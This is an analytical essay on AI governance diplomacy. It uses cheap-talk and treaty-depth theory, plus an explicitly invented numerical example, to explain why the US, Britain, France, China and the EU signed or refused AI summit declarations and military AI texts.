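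Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. In their numerical example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country answers cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even a threat never to cooperate again can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

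Nobody punishes a government for ignoring a summit declaration, so on this theory only shallow commitments should last. This roughly matches what happened after Bletchley and Seoul, when governments kept most of the easy promises and dropped the plan for risk thresholds. Britain and the United States were already setting up their safety institutes when they signed at Bletchley, so the declaration required almost no policy change from either.

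### When cheap talk is informative

Game theorists use "cheap talk" for messages that do not bind the sender or directly affect the sender's payoff. Such messages can still be credible. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when her employer does not. If she is able, she gets a payoff of 2 from a demanding job and 0 from an easy one. If she is not, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one. Sally gains nothing by lying about her ability, so the employer can believe what she says.

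Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that Sally gets 2 from it whatever her ability. She will say she is able whether or not she is, so her employer learns nothing from her answer.

When a summit host asks a government to support AI safety, the government often wants voters and allies to think it is responsible, whether or not it plans to do anything. Its signature on a general statement is therefore weak evidence of its plans.

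Farrell and Rabin also discuss an intermediate case, in which Sally wants to exaggerate her ability a little but would hate a job far beyond her. She can't credibly make a precise claim, because she would always inflate it slightly, but she can credibly make a vague one, because she could exaggerate it only by more than she wants to. Summit declarations may be vague for a similar reason. Governments share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but compete over who builds the technology, so a rough statement that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm may be about as much as they can credibly tell one another.

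### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose a government signs a declaration when the reputation it gains is worth more than the political cost of signing plus the constraint it expects later:

*R* > *P* + *C*

*R* is the reputational gain, *P* is the political damage, and *C* is the chance that the text leads to real restrictions, multiplied by the harm they would do. If the chance is 10% and the harm is 20 units, *C* is 2. All the numbers below are invented.

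| Situation | *R* | *P* | *C* | *P* + *C* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vague text that the government's supporters don't mind | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sign |
| The same text under a new government whose supporters dislike its language | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Refuse |
| The new government again, after the host removes that language | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sign |
| The original government, when an important ally objects | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 | Refuse |
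| The original government, when a more concrete text raises the chance of restrictions to 30% | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 | Refuse |
| The new government and the disliked language, after an accident makes safety more popular | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | Sign |

A change in one factor is enough to reverse a government's decision, and each of the four explanations can account for either a signature or a refusal. Outsiders see only the decision, so they can't tell whether a government that refused disliked the language, feared its ally or expected restrictions. They also can't tell how close the decision was, so a dramatic reversal may come from a small change.

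### The governments compared

| Case | New government | Different text | Ally's stance | Danger or economic stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden, refused in Paris under Trump | Fits | Fits | No sign of it | Possible, since Trump wanted to win the AI race |
| United States: signed in New Delhi under Trump | Does not fit | Fits | No sign of it | Possible, since India is a large market |
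| Britain: signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Sunak, refused in Paris under Starmer | Weak, since Labour first planned stricter rules | Partly fits | Fits | Possible, since Labour wanted growth |
| Britain: signed in New Delhi under Starmer | Does not fit | Weak, since the text was no better on security | Fits | Unclear |
| Britain: proposed a safety agreement under Burnham | Partly fits, with a new leader from the same party | No agreed text yet | Does not fit | Fits |
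| France: signed at Bletchley and removed frontier risk in Paris, both under Macron | Does not fit | France wrote the text | Weak, since the change began before Trump's election | Fits |
| China: signed at Bletchley, in Paris and in New Delhi, but not the Seoul ministerial text | Does not fit | Unclear | No sign of it | Unclear |

#### The United States

Both the American government and the text changed between the Seoul and Paris summits, so the US refusal to sign in Paris doesn't by itself show which change mattered. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that observers saw the refusal as a direct result of the new administration's deregulatory approach. That may be true, but the same administration signed a different text a year later.

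February 2026 is a better test because the United States made three decisions about AI texts within a few weeks. On 5 February, it declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. A week later, it voted against the appointment of a 40-member United Nations scientific panel on AI, joined only by Paraguay (AP, 2026). It did sign the New Delhi declaration, which governments adopted the following week. The president was the same throughout, and the dangers and value of AI hardly changed, so the difference must lie mostly in the texts and the bodies behind them. The New Delhi declaration required the least of the United States and created no institution.

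The sequence also fits a bargaining strategy. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to pressure them, then rejoined after they changed. Refusing to sign in Paris may have worked similarly, since the next host produced a text without most of the language Washington reportedly disliked. No public evidence shows that this was the plan.

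#### Britain

Labour had been in office for seven months when Britain declined to sign in Paris, long enough to start abandoning Sunak's approach if it disagreed with it. Instead, Labour planned to give AISI legal powers, which Sunak had not done. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) describes Conservative and Labour governments as building the country's AI expertise continuously for three years. The change of party therefore explains very little of Britain's decision not to sign.

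Washington's stance fits better, since Britain made the same choice as the United States in both Paris and New Delhi. But Britain has not followed Washington on every AI text. It endorsed the military declaration in A Coruña (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026). It was also a main co-sponsor of a UN resolution on military AI that the United States voted against in December 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues. These are stronger counterexamples than the obscure environmental coalition Britain joined in Paris, because they concern defence, where Britain depends heavily on the United States.

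Britain may have had less to lose on these occasions, since few of the American technology firms it hoped to attract probably cared about a military declaration. If Britain was seeking American goodwill in Paris, any it gained did not last. Britain and the United States announced a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, but Washington suspended it that December, even though Britain had taken several steps to attract American companies, according to the International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship*.

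Burnham's proposal for a safety agreement is the best British evidence that perceived danger matters. When he took office in July 2026, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was warning that countries had a "narrow window" to shape AI or be shaped by it, which is mainly a point about national power. By the end of November, the government was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. AISI had become much more worried in between, but there had been no election or change of party. Burnham had already announced in September that he wanted a global agreement, so AISI's November letter can't have prompted the proposal, but it may explain the stronger language.

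#### France

Economic stakes explain France's retreat better than a new government or a change in the text, given how much of the Paris summit was about attracting investment. Emmanuel Macron was president both when France signed at Bletchley and when it hosted the Paris summit. The change in the text explains little because France was responsible for it.

France was still interested in some kinds of human control. The Paris summit also produced a separate declaration on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons, which Bruun and colleagues list, and France endorsed the A Coruña text a year later. France kept these military questions out of the main statement, where they might have complicated a message about growth and access.

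France signed at every summit, but this doesn't show that it was the most consistent Western government. It hosted one of the summits, and a host that changes its mind can write a text it likes rather than refuse to sign one.

#### China

China has had the same leader throughout, so a change of government cannot explain why it skipped the Seoul ministerial text. Its record on military AI is also uneven. It endorsed the text of the first military AI summit in 2023 but not those of 2024 and 2026, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). China's representative at the 2026 summit in A Coruña nevertheless spoke of openness and practical cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

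Status may partly explain why China signed in Paris but not in Seoul. At Bletchley, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said it "might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions among like-minded countries, Fortune (2023) reported. The Seoul leaders' declaration came from such a group. In Paris, China could present itself as a responsible power while its main rival, the United States, refused to sign. Bruun and colleagues write that some observers took China's signature as a sign that it wanted a larger role in AI governance, and five months later it published its own plan for global cooperation. Signing can therefore become more attractive when a rival refuses and less attractive when an ally does. But China also signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, where the United States signed too, and nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know why China did not sign at Seoul.

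#### Danger and money

The effects of danger and economic stakes are hard to test together because they can push a government in opposite directions. Frontier models became more dangerous between 2023 and early 2026, but the summit declarations became weaker. Danger may still have influenced the declarations if the money at stake grew faster, but that explanation is not much use unless someone measures the two separately, because otherwise it fits every outcome.

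American policy in 2026 shows both forces. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, despite its efforts to sell American AI abroad. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) places this in a series of reversals. The administration had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", but it was evidently willing to act when it saw a specific threat to national security. However, it acted alone and made no commitment to other governments when it imposed or lifted the restrictions.

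Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The accident that raises *R* from 5 to 8 in the invented example would be such a crisis. A crisis could also make each government more determined to control the technology on its own, as the American restrictions on foreign users suggest.

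### Similar military texts under two American governments

Military AI offers the comparison that the civilian summits lack, because American governments of both parties faced similar texts on the same subjects.

| Text | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of the military AI summits | Endorsed in 2023 and 2024 | Not endorsed in 2026 |
| UN resolution on military AI | Voted for it in 2024 | Voted against it in 2025 |
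| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted for it in 2024 | Voted against it in 2025 |

The Biden administration had also led its own political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. All three changes came after Trump took office, which is good evidence that the new government mattered.

The differences between the 2024 and 2025 resolutions on autonomous weapons do not obviously explain the votes. The General Assembly arranged two days of consultations in New York in the 2024 resolution, but only encouraged states to talk further in the 2025 version. Although it asked for less in 2025, the United States changed its vote from yes to no. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration is probably part of the reason, along with greater geopolitical tension and specific objections to the wording.

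The 2025 resolution on military AI went a little further than its predecessor. In 2024, states asked the UN secretary-general to collect their views, and in 2025 they agreed to three days of informal talks in Geneva. The United Nations recorded that the General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States voted against it along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

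In their *Explanation of vote*, American diplomats promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but said they welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN. This supports the reports that multilateral governance had deterred the United States from signing the Paris statement.

The military AI summits are outside the UN, however, and three months later the United States refused to sign their declaration too. By then the declaration had become more concrete. It listed 20 principles, in which signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) cites a UN researcher who advised on the process and said that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in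 a non-binding text. Several people at the summit also told her that tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate to sign.

Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. Spain's list later reached 45 countries, still well below the more than 60 that had endorsed the 2024 text. Since many countries that had not changed government also did not sign, the American refusal probably had more than one cause.

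**Governments that endorse human control of AI in general terms may not accept it for nuclear weapons.** In 2025 the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution demanding that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS. That includes Britain, France and China, which have all endorsed human control of AI in more general terms. They may have objected to something else in the resolution, such as its language looking forward to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. But the vote is what we would expect from Downs and colleagues' argument when a principle begins to affect something a government values highly.

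### The EU signed and then slowed its own law

The EU signed at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Paris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke straight after Vance and was also optimistic. She said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion of public investment to add to €150 billion from private companies, CSIS reported.

At the end of 2025, the Commission moved to simplify its AI Act and slow its implementation. It said countries had been late to appoint the authorities that would enforce the law, and technical standards for high-risk uses were not ready. Bruun and colleagues note that some commentators blamed intense lobbying by the United States and by companies. If they were right, American pressure influenced the EU's law but did not stop any European government from signing a summit declaration.

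Although the EU became less strict in some respects, in July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models assess the risk of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

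The EU's signatures on summit declarations were therefore a poor guide to its policy. They gave no sign of its new guidance on the risks discussed at Bletchley, or of its later delay to other parts of the law. The same leader headed the Commission throughout, so a change of leadership does not explain these shifts.

### Does a refusal show that words have a cost?

The United States refused to sign the declaration in Paris, even though signing would have spared it a row with France. Signing must therefore have had some disadvantage, which is a good argument against treating summit declarations as cheap talk in the strict sense.

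But the drawback of signing may have been purely domestic. Signing a text on "inclusive and sustainable" AI would have annoyed Trump's supporters even if no official acted on it. In that case, the refusal shows that the words mattered in American politics, but not whether they could make AI safer.

The American statement to the UN partly supports this reply. In it, diplomats complained that a report on cybersecurity mentioned gender and the UN's development goals, which they said had "no place" there. Yet the United States joined the consensus on the cybersecurity resolution and dissociated itself from particular paragraphs of the report. It evidently tolerates language it dislikes when it wants the rest of a text. The Paris statement offered it little it wanted, so even a modest political disadvantage could have been enough to keep it from signing.

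The same diplomats also gave a reason that was not domestic, arguing that the military AI resolution risked "starting down" a path to a global regime with centralised control. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and in September 2025 a group of 42 states said it was ready to move towards negotiating a new instrument. A government that never wants such an agreement has some reason to oppose the first meeting, even though three days of informal talks cannot restrict anyone directly. In the notation of the example, both *P* and *C* were probably above zero for Washington.

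Domestic politics does not explain Britain's refusal well. Ministers faced criticism at home for refusing to sign in Paris, and no large group of British voters was demanding that they refuse. If signing would have done Starmer serious political harm, that harm would have come mostly from abroad.

Other governments can also learn more from a signature when signing hurts a leader politically at home. Biden lost little by endorsing AI safety, so his signature was weak evidence of how much he would give up for it. Trump has spent two years attacking international rules for AI, so if he signed a text on loss of control, other governments would have better reason to think he meant it.

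### Has either government disowned the Bletchley Declaration?

Neither the United States nor Britain appears to have publicly disowned the Bletchley Declaration. Trump made no announcement about it when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Vance did not say in Paris that the United States was withdrawing its name. British ministers denied that they were backtracking.

Helfer's work on treaties suggests why governments did not withdraw from the earlier declarations. Governments rarely leave shallow agreements, because these require nothing new of them. Trump did abandon the Iran nuclear deal, which was as non-binding as the Bletchley Declaration, but that deal required the United States to keep lifting sanctions. How much an agreement requires seems to matter more here than whether it is legally binding.

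Remaining a signatory is therefore weak evidence that a government still believes what it endorsed. An open withdrawal would have been more informative. Helfer points out that when a state announces its exit from a treaty and explains why, it exposes itself to scrutiny and so shows a kind of respect for the rules. A government that just stops mentioning a declaration gives the other signatories no stated reasons to respond to.

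Helfer also argues that an occasional refusal to join a treaty does little harm to a country's reputation, while a string of refusals can damage it about as much as a record of broken promises. The damage is greatest when the country helped to negotiate the texts. If the same is true of declarations, Britain's single refusal in Paris should have done little harm. The United States is at greater risk because it has also opposed several UN resolutions and the scientific panel, and stayed out of the military text after endorsing two earlier ones. Its signature in New Delhi repairs only a little of this damage, because that text required so little.

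### How much a few signatures can prove

Only four AI summits have taken place, and the changes between them overlapped. In the months before Paris, Trump returned to office, the host and the text changed, and investment grew. The military votes help separate the effects of these changes for the United States, but there is no equally close comparison for Britain or France.

The choice of cases is also lopsided. Britain and the United States attracted nearly all the attention in Paris, but four other Bletchley signatories did not sign there either. Of these, the Philippines and Türkiye later endorsed the military declaration in A Coruña, while Israel and Saudi Arabia did not. These four governments' reasons could support or undermine any of the four explanations, but few people seem to have asked for them.

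Hosts draft these texts to win signatures. A host who expects a government to object to a sentence can remove it before anyone has to refuse, and outsiders may never learn that it existed. A long list of signatories therefore reflects how well the host predicted objections as much as what the governments believe. The organisers in A Coruña kept more of their specific principles and lost many of the signatures that earlier military texts had attracted. No host of a civilian AI summit has risked losing signatures in this way since Seoul.
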